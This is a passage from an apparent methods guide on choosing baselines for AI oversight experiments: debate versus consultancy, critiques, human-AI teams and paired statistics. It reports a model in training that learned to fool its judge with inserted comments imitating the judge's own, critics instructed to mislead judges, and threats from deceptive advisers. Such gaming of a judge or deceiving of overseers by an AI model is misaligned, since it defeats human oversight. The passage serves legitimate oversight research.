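Open consultancy was a much stronger baseline. On questions with a hidden source text, judges were more accurate with it than with open debate. On the other tasks, the best debate judge did about equally well in both formats, and weaker judges did better in open consultancy. But judges accepted the consultant's choice about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they caught many more of the strong model's wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of its right ones.

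Average accuracy was therefore higher with open consultancy or about the same, while accuracy on the strong model's mistakes was higher with debate. When a consultant is right 84% of the time, its mistakes make up only 16% of the cases in the average, so reporting only the average can hide a large improvement in catching errors.

### Two consultants instead of a debate

Even open consultancy differs from debate in two ways. The judge hears only one side, and nobody replies to it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separates these effects with two new baselines. In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers average the two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's argument.

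Averaging corrects for a judge's tendency to believe every consultant too readily, since that bias affects both answers equally. Reading the two cases together also lets the judge compare them. Any remaining advantage of debate over double consultancy comes from the debaters answering each other.

Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and single consultancy, so most of debate's apparent benefit came from hearing both sides and a smaller part came from rebuttal. Training experiments gave better evidence for debate. Judge accuracy rose by 4 points when Arnesen and colleagues trained a small Llama model to win debates, but training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

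Arnesen and colleagues also strengthened the baseline. Their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, at first agreed with consultants 72% of the time, so they retrained it to be less trusting. But the debaters had trained for debate, while the consultants had trained only to win single consultancies. The gap might have narrowed further if the consultants had trained to make a case that the judge would read beside a rival's.

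Elasky and colleagues used the term "double consultancy" for a different baseline. In their compute test, two consultants each defended a solution they had reached independently, so both could defend the same wrong answer and the judge might hear no case against it.

Their appendix compares two consultants with one. Scores here are macro-F1, which calculates F1 separately for correct and incorrect answers and averages the two:

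| Debaters and judge | One consultant | Two consultants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, judged by Qwen3.5 35B | 0.695 | 0.717 | +0.021 (p = 0.24) |
| Qwen3.5 35B, judged by Qwen3 4B | 0.694 | 0.638 | −0.056 (p = 0.003) |

Neither difference is a gap between consultancy and debate, although the paper's main text could give that impression. With the larger models, debate scored 0.833, still about 0.12 higher than consultancy with the second consultant added. With the smaller models, debate had no lead over even a single consultant. The claim that extra computation doesn't explain debate's advantage therefore rests on one pair of models.

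### Five pairs of models and one critique

In the main experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a strong model proposed a solution and a second copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, and the researchers did not assign either copy an answer to defend. The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

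Debate beat consultancy with three of the five pairs of models, by 14.0 macro-F1 points for the larger Qwen pair, 14.0 for Gemini and 15.7 for Claude Opus. For Qwen, Elasky and colleagues consider the 7.3-point gain with the simpler judge prompt more reliable. The other two pairs showed no clear effect, at +1.4 and −0.2 points.

The published error rates allow a comparison of more baselines, in terms of accuracy:

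| Debaters / judge | Approve everything | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Critic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B (code) | 73.7% | 78.3% | 80.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5% | 75.8% | 80.8% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 90.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5% | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.0% | 80.7% | 78.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B / 20B (code) | 67.7% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 83.1% | 79.8% |
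| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B (code) | 65.2% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% |

Debate's gains look smaller in accuracy than in macro-F1. For the larger Qwen pair, its lead over consultancy is 7.4 points in accuracy and 14.0 in macro-F1. Debate helped mostly by exposing incorrect solutions, which were only about a quarter of that set but get as much weight as correct ones in macro-F1. For the three pairs that gained, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell sharply, from roughly 61%, 49% and 70% under consultancy to 33%, 22% and 47% under debate, which is still high.

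A single critique did as well as a full debate. With the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict in both formats on 94% to 99% of the problems. For the larger Qwen pair, reviewing a solution cost $0.021 with one critique, $0.035 with consultancy and $0.059 with full debate, excluding the cost of producing the solution, which was the same in every format. The critique was also more accurate than consultancy. Anyone who proposes several rounds of debate should compare them with a single critique.

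Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at spotting errors than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of summarising them. The first condition follows almost by arithmetic, because a judge who follows the critic will gain about as much as the critic's lead over the judge. The second reflects real differences in how judges behave. The GPT-OSS judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but 31% under debate, while the larger Qwen judge stayed at 98% or above. An AI reviewer made these classifications without a human check, but the drop is probably too large to be just labelling error.

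In one debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The GPT-OSS judge responded by describing a special case for zero that the program did not contain, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The researchers acknowledge that the two conditions are a hypothesis, since they come from only five pairs of models. Neither condition held for the pairs that showed no gain, so the experiment can't show whether the failure of just one would be enough to prevent a gain.

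### A stronger judge raises the baseline

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the larger pair's judge with the debaters' own model, Qwen3.5 122B, and reran the verdicts on the same transcripts. Together with the change of prompt, this gives four versions of one comparison:

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
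| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 |

The debate score hardly changes from row to row. Debate's lead over the baseline shrinks by more than four-fifths because the baseline improves, and in the last row the lead is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.121). The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test, which made the smaller judge reject correct solutions.

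Simplifying the prompt does not always make a comparison fairer. A simpler prompt lowered the GPT-OSS judge's scores in all four formats, partly because formatting errors made more of its verdicts unreadable. Each arm therefore needs its own prompt, chosen on separate questions, just as each arm of a forecasting comparison needs its own rescaling factor.

Errors in the answer key can also affect debate more than its baseline. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, judges approved 90% of the solutions marked wrong when they saw a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, and an automated review flagged problems in 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. Good arguments can persuade a judge to approve a correct solution, but that approval counts as an error if a faulty test marked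 the solution wrong.

### What the judge adds to the critic

For the three pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 stayed within about 3 points of the critic's. The judge's accuracy was 1.5 points below the critic's for Qwen, 0.9 above for Gemini and 2.5 above for Claude Opus. The last two differences are about one and three puzzles out of 120. A developer who used the critic's verdict alone would have had almost the same labels at lower cost.

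The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a strong model can find errors in its own kind of work, and that some weaker judges can pass those findings on. It gives little evidence that the judge adds accuracy beyond the critic's. For the larger Qwen pair, the critic's macro-F1 was about 0.86, calculated from the published counts. The same model scored about 0.80 when it acted as judge and saw only the answer. The strong model's score depends on its instructions, so this baseline needs as much tuning as the others.

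Supporters of debate can reply that a strong model alone isn't a usable alternative if it might be deceptive. A deceptive model could score 90% on a benchmark and still approve a flawed program in the one case that mattered.

This reply is right about the strong model, but it applies to the critic too. A judge who almost always ends up agreeing with the critic offers little protection if the critic is dishonest. The critics in these experiments were told to work with the proposer towards a correct verdict, so the results don't show how the judges would handle sabotage. Testing that would require telling critics to mislead and comparing the judge's verdicts with and without a critic.

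### Measuring the reward for truth

The measure that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose in place of judge accuracy is called the agent score difference. Let p(true) be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the model argues for it, and p(false) the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the model argues for that one:

agent score difference = ln p(true) − ln p(false)

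The two probabilities come from different conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. Three judges show how the measure works:

believes the truth at 0.8 and the lie at 0.6: ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = 0.29  
believes everything: ln 1 − ln 1 = 0  
believes the truth at 0.8 and the lie at 0.2: ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = 1.39

Honesty does not help a model win the second judge's approval, but it helps a great deal with the third. In a debate between identical models that speak at the same time, swapping their sides produces the same transcript. The probabilities must then add up to 1, and the measure gives the same information as the judge's score.

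The measure also makes the judge alone a fair baseline. A judge who hears no arguments still rewards a model for agreeing with what the judge already believes, and this reward is larger when the judge knows the subject. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several formats on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used a version of the measure based on Brier scores, which runs from −2 to 2:

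| Format | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side, no questions | 1.23 |
| Assigned consultancy with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate led consultancy by at least 1.0 and the judge alone by 0.13 to 0.19. The lead over the judge alone corresponds to raising the average probability of the true answer from about 81% to between 84% and 86%. With 100 questions and one judge, this is only weak evidence of a benefit. The lead over consultancy mostly reflects how badly consultancy did. Letting the judge question the consultant seems to have made the judge easier to manipulate, since a single argument without questions did far less harm.

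The measure also has limits. It depends on models that lie when told to, and GPT-4's weak performance as a dishonest consultant shows that such lies may be easier to catch than those of a model with its own reasons for deceiving. Because the measure is an average, a format could reward honesty on most questions and still reward lying on a few. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend studying the worst cases as well.

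### Separate baselines for honest and dishonest advice

Suppose an overseer measures four methods twice, first with a strong model that tries to answer correctly and then with one that always promotes the wrong answer:

| Method | Honest model | Dishonest model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 90% | 0% |
| Judge alone | 65% | 65% |
| Judge with open consultancy | 87% | 25% |
| Judge with debate | 85% | 70% |

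In the honest column, the baseline is the strong model alone, and debate scores 5 points lower. In the dishonest column, the baseline is the judge alone, because almost anything beats the strong model there and an overseer who suspects deception can always ignore the advice. Debate scores 5 points higher than the judge alone, and consultancy scores 40 points lower.

The two columns also show how much distrust would justify the cost in accuracy. If the model is dishonest on a share d of the questions, debate and the strong model tie when:

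90(1 − d) = 85(1 − d) + 70d  
d = 5 / 75 = 6.7%

An overseer who expects deception on more than about one question in fifteen should prefer debate. The threshold would be lower if wrongly approving an answer did more harm than wrongly rejecting one. An average over both columns would hide this choice, because it would depend on the mix of honest and dishonest cases the researcher happened to test.

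In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two models look for the source of their disagreement and change their answers. On hard exam questions where the models first gave different answers and one was right, judges reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for a standard debate in which neither model could concede. Picking one of the two answers at random would score 50%, so the debate baseline was no better than guessing.

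Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest and say that both formats are vulnerable otherwise. Their result therefore belongs in the honest column, where the baseline is the stronger model's first answer to the same questions. They also assume that the judge nearly always accepts an answer once the models agree on it. When the models often agree, accuracy depends mostly on them, and the judge offers little protection if they agree on a false answer.

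A stricter standard for dishonest advice is how often the overseer could accept a false claim, whatever the adviser does. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, develop limits on this rate for a person who checks a model's claim piece by piece. Their example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 20 requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a flawed schedule fails the check at least 5% of the time, however persuasive the model is.

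More checks make it more likely that a false claim is caught, but each one also gives a tired or careless reviewer another chance to reject a sound schedule. Zhang and colleagues therefore set separate limits on accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. These guarantees hold only when the overseer knows how likely each check is to expose a false claim, which a judge reading a free-form debate usually doesn't.

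### Training a model against its judge

Training is a harder test of a judge, because it rewards the model for finding whatever the judge gets wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as the only reward. In the baseline, the judge read the solution alone. In the debate arm, the judge also read a critique, which the model being trained also wrote. A third run based the reward on the correct answers, which gives an approximate ceiling.

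The best accuracies on problems kept out of training were 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the ceiling. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

Comparing the best scores understates debate's advantage. The baseline's accuracy fell after its peak as the model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that imitated the judge's own. Accuracy under debate stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training, so the 72.6% is in effect a best result chosen in hindsight. Scores at a stopping point fixed in advance would be a more useful comparison.

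Besides the critique, the two arms differed in how they were trained. The debate arm used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch of examples trained the model to solve problems. Slower learning could itself delay the point at which a model starts to exploit its judge. The matching baseline is a run without a critic at the same reduced learning rate. Debate also needed more training steps to reach its peak, so a claim about efficiency would have to count the extra steps.

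The judge remained vulnerable to the critic. Without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every exchange, so the researchers capped critiques at 150 words. They also tried a weaker judge with a critic instructed to mislead it. That critic reported arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge believed it. The model's solutions still became about as accurate as in the ordinary debate runs, but the judge's verdicts were less reliable.

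## People assisted by AI

Most judges in the debate experiments were models. In practice, the overseer is often a person who can see an AI's verdict, read its critique or question the AI in a chat before making the decision. Researchers can easily test whether this person does better with the AI's help than without it, but they need more experimental arms to test whether the person also does better than the AI alone or a formula that combines their separate opinions.

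### Four arms

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 model outputs and knows the right verdict on each. It can compare four ways of judging them:

1. People judge the outputs alone.
2. The AI judges the outputs alone.
3. People judge the outputs after seeing the AI's verdicts.
4. People and the AI judge separately, and a rule fixed in advance combines their verdicts.

The rule in the fourth arm keeps the AI's verdict where the AI is confident and uses the person's verdict elsewhere. The AI is confident about 800 outputs and gets 740 of them right. It gets 110 of the other 200 right. People working alone are right 70% of the time in both groups, so the rule produces 740 + 140 = 880 correct verdicts.

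| Arm | Right verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 700 | 70% |
| AI alone | 850 | 85% |
| People who see the AI's verdicts | 800 | 80% |
| Fixed rule | 880 | 88% |

augmentation (gain over people alone): 80 − 70 = +10 points  
synergy (gain over the better of the two alone): 80 − 85 = −5 points  
gain over the fixed rule: 80 − 88 = −8 points

A study with only the two human arms would report a 10-point improvement. But the laboratory would get better verdicts without the people, and even better ones by using them on only a fifth of the outputs.

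*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) analyses rules that keep any verdict on which the person and the AI agree. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and a rule that always sides with the AI scores the same as the AI alone. To beat both the person and the AI, a rule needs more information than their two verdicts, such as the AI's confidence or a second person's opinion. Because these rules keep every agreed verdict, they can't correct a mistake that the person and the AI share.

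### The evidence from 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the first three arms but did not have to report the fourth. The review expresses their 370 results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

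| People with AI, compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, on decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, on creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

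On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the two together did worse than whichever was better alone. The result for creating content is based on only 34 effects and could be zero, although it differs significantly from the result for decisions, which make up most oversight.

One experiment in the review shows the effect of relative strength. Participants from the same pool used the same interface to spot fake hotel reviews and to classify images of birds, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks.

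| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

On the hotel reviews, people working with the AI reached worse verdicts than the AI alone, even though augmentation, the gain over people working alone, makes that task look like the better use of AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

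Both averages may be somewhat biased. The review found signs that studies showing augmentation were more likely to be published, so 0.64 may be too high. It found no such signs for synergy, but the synergy baseline is the better of two measured scores, so it includes some luck, as does the score of a best member chosen in hindsight. If the person and the AI were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the baseline would be about 1.1 points too high on average.

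The age of the AI systems is a more serious limitation. The search ended seven months after ChatGPT's release, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The average is therefore weak evidence about conversations with current models. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also note in *Confirmation bias* that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The split by relative strength is more useful for prediction, because models will outperform people on more tasks as they improve, and on such tasks the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

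*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) reanalyzes the experiments and argues that they gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. The typical study had one session, about 30 trials and no practice. Participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 papers behind the review. Synergy averaged 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, but both intervals include zero. When the AI also explained its answers, synergy averaged 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

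This evidence is tentative. The group with both feedback and explanations contains only 24 effects, and no study assigned feedback at random, so studies with feedback may differ in other ways. Overseers often lack a right answer to learn from, so they would have to practise on cases that experts have already settled.

### Two early oversight experiments

The experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatted with an assistant about exam questions, had a second task. In this task, called QuALITY, people had five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. The paper reports unusually many baselines for its time:

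| Arm | Exam questions (MMLU) | Stories (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, shown five solved examples | 61.9% | |
| Model, best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

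People with the model beat the strongest version of the model alone by about 10 points on both tasks, so the result shows synergy as well as augmentation. The result depends partly on who took part, because the researchers excluded the best unaided reader of the stories, as they had on the exam questions. That reader had scored 89%, higher than even the assisted group's vote.

The paper has no arm that combines separate answers from people and the model. A rough estimate shows how much this could matter. Suppose people know some answers and guess among the four choices otherwise. A score of 57.2% then means they know about 43% of the answers:

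0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 0.57

If they kept the answers they knew and copied the model's direct answer to every other question, they would score:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756

That is almost exactly the 75.4% that people reached by talking with the model. With the model's best-of-20 answers, the same rule would give 80%. On the stories, it would give 72% or 77%, depending on the version of the model, compared with 76.8% for the assisted participants. These estimates are probably too high, because the questions people can't answer are likely to be harder for the model too, and people can't always tell whether they know an answer. But the rule, which involves no conversation, could plausibly account for most of the gain.

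Recchia and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in the original data. On the exam questions, participants exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, as might happen if they deferred to the model when unsure. The pattern did not appear on the stories, and it doesn't prove that conversation was useless, because hard questions also take longer to discuss.

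In the other early experiment, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code. OpenAI's contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, reviewed code either alone or starting from the critic's comments. Their reviews were much more complete with the critic than without it, but no more complete than the critic's own. Their contribution was to remove false alarms, so the teams reported fewer invented bugs than the critic alone, though more than people alone.

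The critic alone was a demanding baseline. The researchers could make it list more or fewer problems, which showed how many false alarms came with each level of completeness. The teams had fewer false alarms than the critic at the same level of completeness, so their advantage did not come only from being more cautious.

This study also had no fixed-rule baseline. One such rule would merge a contractor's independent review with the critic's, keeping every bug either found and both sets of false alarms. The contractors instead began with the critic's list and seldom added to it, so they may have missed bugs they would have found alone. Another missing baseline is a second model that filters the critic's comments, which would show whether removing false alarms requires a person.

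### Rating the answers of newer models

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues does include a fixed rule, so it shows where the gain came from. The rule kept the AI's verdict if more than 62% of its repeated answers agreed, and otherwise used a vote of unaided people. People decided 280 of the 1,918 sentences. They were right on 71.3% of those, compared with 60.5% for the AI:

280 / 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

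The study's best system, in which people also saw the AI's evidence, beat the AI alone by 3.6 points. The rule, which involves no interaction, therefore accounts for 1.6 of those points. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences, which slightly inflates the rule's result, but the rule also beat the AI at a range of other cut-offs.

The benefit of assistance disappeared in a later wave, when the raters had become more practised. The rule scored 90.3% with these raters unaided. Seeing evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it (p = 0.004).

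Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that participants knew little about, including contract law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. In their first study, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time when asked directly. People's accuracy rose from 55% unaided to 71%, still 4 points below what they would have scored by copying the model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which brought no clear overall benefit but helped on questions the model got wrong.

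The second study gave 106 freelancers GPT-4's answer to each question, again right 75% of the time, and about 20 minutes to research the question online. They scored 74%, and those who also received the model's suggestions about what to check scored 73%. Ten other people, who were not randomly assigned, researched the same questions without any AI and also averaged 73%, with a standard error of nearly 4 points. Without this search-only group, the whole improvement over a first guess might have looked like a benefit of AI, so the "human alone" arm should include the tools that people would normally use.

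Two studies from 2026 used newer models, though neither tested the strongest ones available by the end of the year. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined people with GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The people's vote scored 49.9%, the model 68.9% and the best fixed rule for combining them 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points over the model alone is about four questions out of 952, and the rule was the best of three on the test questions themselves, so the gain is not evidence of a real improvement.

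A perfect rule could have gained much more, because people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. The model's confidence did not identify those questions. On the three deception datasets, it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. This is a serious problem for oversight, because a rule that relies on confidence would not pick the right questions to send to a person.

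*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then in a chat with a model. People alone scored 55.5%, GPT-4o 71% and a small Llama model 39%. People gained an estimated 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but gains over people alone would normally count as augmentation. Adding them to 55.5% gives about 80% and 72%, so both pairs probably did better than their stronger member alone, by roughly 8 and 16 points.

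People also improved on questions the model could not solve alone, which suggests they did more than copy answers. But whether the model can solve a question alone depends on how someone asks it. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the chat and didn't later contradict itself. Asking the model each question several times, in different wordings, and taking a vote would give a stronger baseline.

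### Why people gain less than they could

People often follow the AI when it is wrong. In a study by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, which cancelled the benefit. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence gained 8 points when the AI was right and lost nothing when it was wrong.

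Checking the answer does not always solve the problem. The freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, including the wrong ones. They may have treated support for any one of the model's claims as support for its conclusion.

People also ignore good advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person switched only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong. Urging people to trust the AI more would raise the first figure but probably lower the second, because people have trouble telling good advice from bad.

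In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet radiologists who could see its predictions did no better on average than those who could not, according to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that they also treated its predictions as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image.

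Treating a person's and an AI's opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence is the same error as extremizing a pool whose members share their evidence. A person can make this error and still give the AI too little weight when the two disagree. Suppose a patient has even odds of having a disease before the scan, and the same shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to say 80%. The probability should stay at 80%, but treating the two opinions as independent raises it to 94%. An AI that uses information the radiologist lacks could therefore be a better partner than a more accurate AI that reads the same image.

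Better AI can also weaken the motive to check it. If 99 of 100 outputs are sound, a reviewer who inspects them all will usually find nothing, and an employer has to pay more to keep the reviewer careful. Short experiments with fresh participants may miss this effect, so assisted reviewers could perform better in them than they would with the same assistance after a year of routine work.

### The missing baseline

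A fixed rule avoids some of these problems because people never see the AI's verdict. *Beyond AI advice* tested a simple rule in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. This rule was more accurate than people advised by the AI in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall. In 16 further comparisons where the advised people also saw explanations, the rule was more accurate in 11 and less accurate in 3. All three less accurate results came from a hotel review task on which unaided people were barely better than chance.

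The rule's accuracy is easy to calculate if everyone errs independently. Let h be a person's accuracy and a the AI's. When the AI is right, at least one of the two people must agree with it. When the AI is wrong, both people must be right:

accuracy = a × (1 − (1 − h)²) + (1 − a) × h²  
for a = 0.85 and h = 0.7: 0.85 × 0.91 + 0.15 × 0.49 = 84.7%  
for a = 0.85 and h = 0.8: 0.85 × 0.96 + 0.15 × 0.64 = 91.2%

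In the first case the rule does slightly worse than the AI alone, so it does not guarantee synergy. It is a baseline for the claim that interaction helps, but a study that claims that people help still needs to compare against the AI alone.

The published comparison favours the rule in one respect, because the rule needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases while the advised arm always used one. To match the human effort, the advised arm would need a second reviewer equally often.

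For oversight, it also matters which errors the rule makes. Compared with advised people, it was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time:

gain when the AI is right: 0.77 × 10.4 = 8.0 points  
loss when the AI is wrong: 0.23 × 11.9 = 2.7 points

The rule is better if all errors are equally harmful. Advised people are better if accepting one of the AI's mistakes does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct verdict, which could easily be the case when the review is meant to catch a dangerous output.

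Researchers probably omit the fixed rule mostly because they set out to answer a different question, such as whether an interface helps its users. Laws and professional rules also often require a person to make the final decision, and open-ended work such as a code review is harder to combine than a yes-or-no verdict. Cost is seldom a good reason to omit the rule, because if people and the AI have already judged the same items separately, researchers can calculate its score without recruiting anyone else, as *Beyond AI advice* did with data from earlier experiments.

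## Running the comparison and wording the result

An invented example shows how to combine these baselines in one experiment. A laboratory has 400 code changes written by an AI model, 200 of which contain a bug. It wants to know how well a panel of five reviewers judges the changes after reading debates between two copies of a strong model.

| Arm | Right verdicts | Accuracy | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
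| Approve everything | 200 | 50% | $0 |
| Average reviewer | 272 | 68% | $5 |
| Reviewer chosen beforehand | 296 | 74% | $5 |
| Majority of five reviewers | 300 | 75% | $25 |
| Weighted pool of the five | 308 | 77% | $25 |
| Strong model alone | 324 | 81% | $0.10 |
| Nine samples of the strong model, with a vote | 336 | 84% | $0.90 |
| Panel of five aided by debate | 332 | 83% | $41 |

### Before anyone sees a score

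The laboratory first writes its claim in one sentence that names the task, the method, the measure and the main baseline: "On code changes like these, five reviewers who read debates are right more often than the strong model alone." It aims to make the most ambitious of the four claims, that its method is the best available.

The written plan also lists the other baselines, the number of changes to judge and how to treat missing answers. Under the plan, the laboratory would treat two methods as equally accurate if they differ by less than 3 points, or 12 verdicts in 400. Keeping a dated copy outside the team makes it harder to switch to an easier baseline later.

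The laboratory next uses 150 other changes, from different projects, to pick the best single reviewer and fit the pool's weights. It tries ten prompts for the strong model alone and ten for the debaters, then freezes every setting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends stating this tuning budget in the report, so that readers can see whether the baseline got as much tuning as the method.

Leaving the items used to tune a method in the test set can create an apparent gain. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) audited systems that answer questions about long videos from a few selected frames. On three sets of 200 questions, Lin's own method beat evenly spaced frames by 4.7 points (p = 0.0017), but Lin had developed the method on one of those sets. After Lin dropped that set and added 700 fresh questions from the same benchmark, the gain fell to 1.6 points (p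 = 0.24).

### Scoring every arm on the same items

All arms judge the same 400 changes. The laboratory divides ten reviewers into two groups with equal average scores on the tuning changes. One group works unaided and the other reads the debates, so nobody judges a change twice.

All arms also share one answer key and one program for extracting verdicts from the models' replies. The choice of program can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of method does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), changing only the rule for extracting answers from one model's output raised that model's measured accuracy on school mathematics from 23.2% to 56.6%.

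It is also worth checking that each arm received its intended input. Lin first reported a gain from adding soundtrack transcripts, then discovered that 400 of the clips had no transcripts. When Lin supplied them after the question, as planned, accuracy fell by 10 points on one set and 13 on the other.

### Testing the paired difference

The panel scored 2 points higher than the strong model alone. Because both judged the same changes, the laboratory can see where the difference came from:

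| | Panel right | Panel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 296 | 28 |
| Model wrong | 36 | 40 |

McNemar's test uses only the 64 changes on which one was right and the other wrong. If the two methods were equally accurate, each of these would be like a coin toss, and the panel would win about 32, give or take 4. It won 36. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which b and c are the two counts of disagreements:

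(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (8 − 1)² / 64 = 0.77

The test statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. Here p is 0.38, so the 2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

An interval is more informative than the p-value because it gives the range of differences that fit the data:

standard error: √(64 − 8² / 400) / 400 = 0.020, or 2.0 points  
95% interval: 2 ± 1.96 × 2.0, or about −2 to +6 points

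McNemar's test requires a right or wrong verdict from each arm. The average reviewer doesn't have one, since two of the five may be right on a change and three wrong. The paired bootstrap handles this case, as well as Brier scores and macro-F1:

1. List the 400 changes with both arms' scores on each.
2. Draw 400 changes from the list at random, allowing repeats, and keep each change's two scores together.
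3. Calculate the difference between the arms in this sample.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

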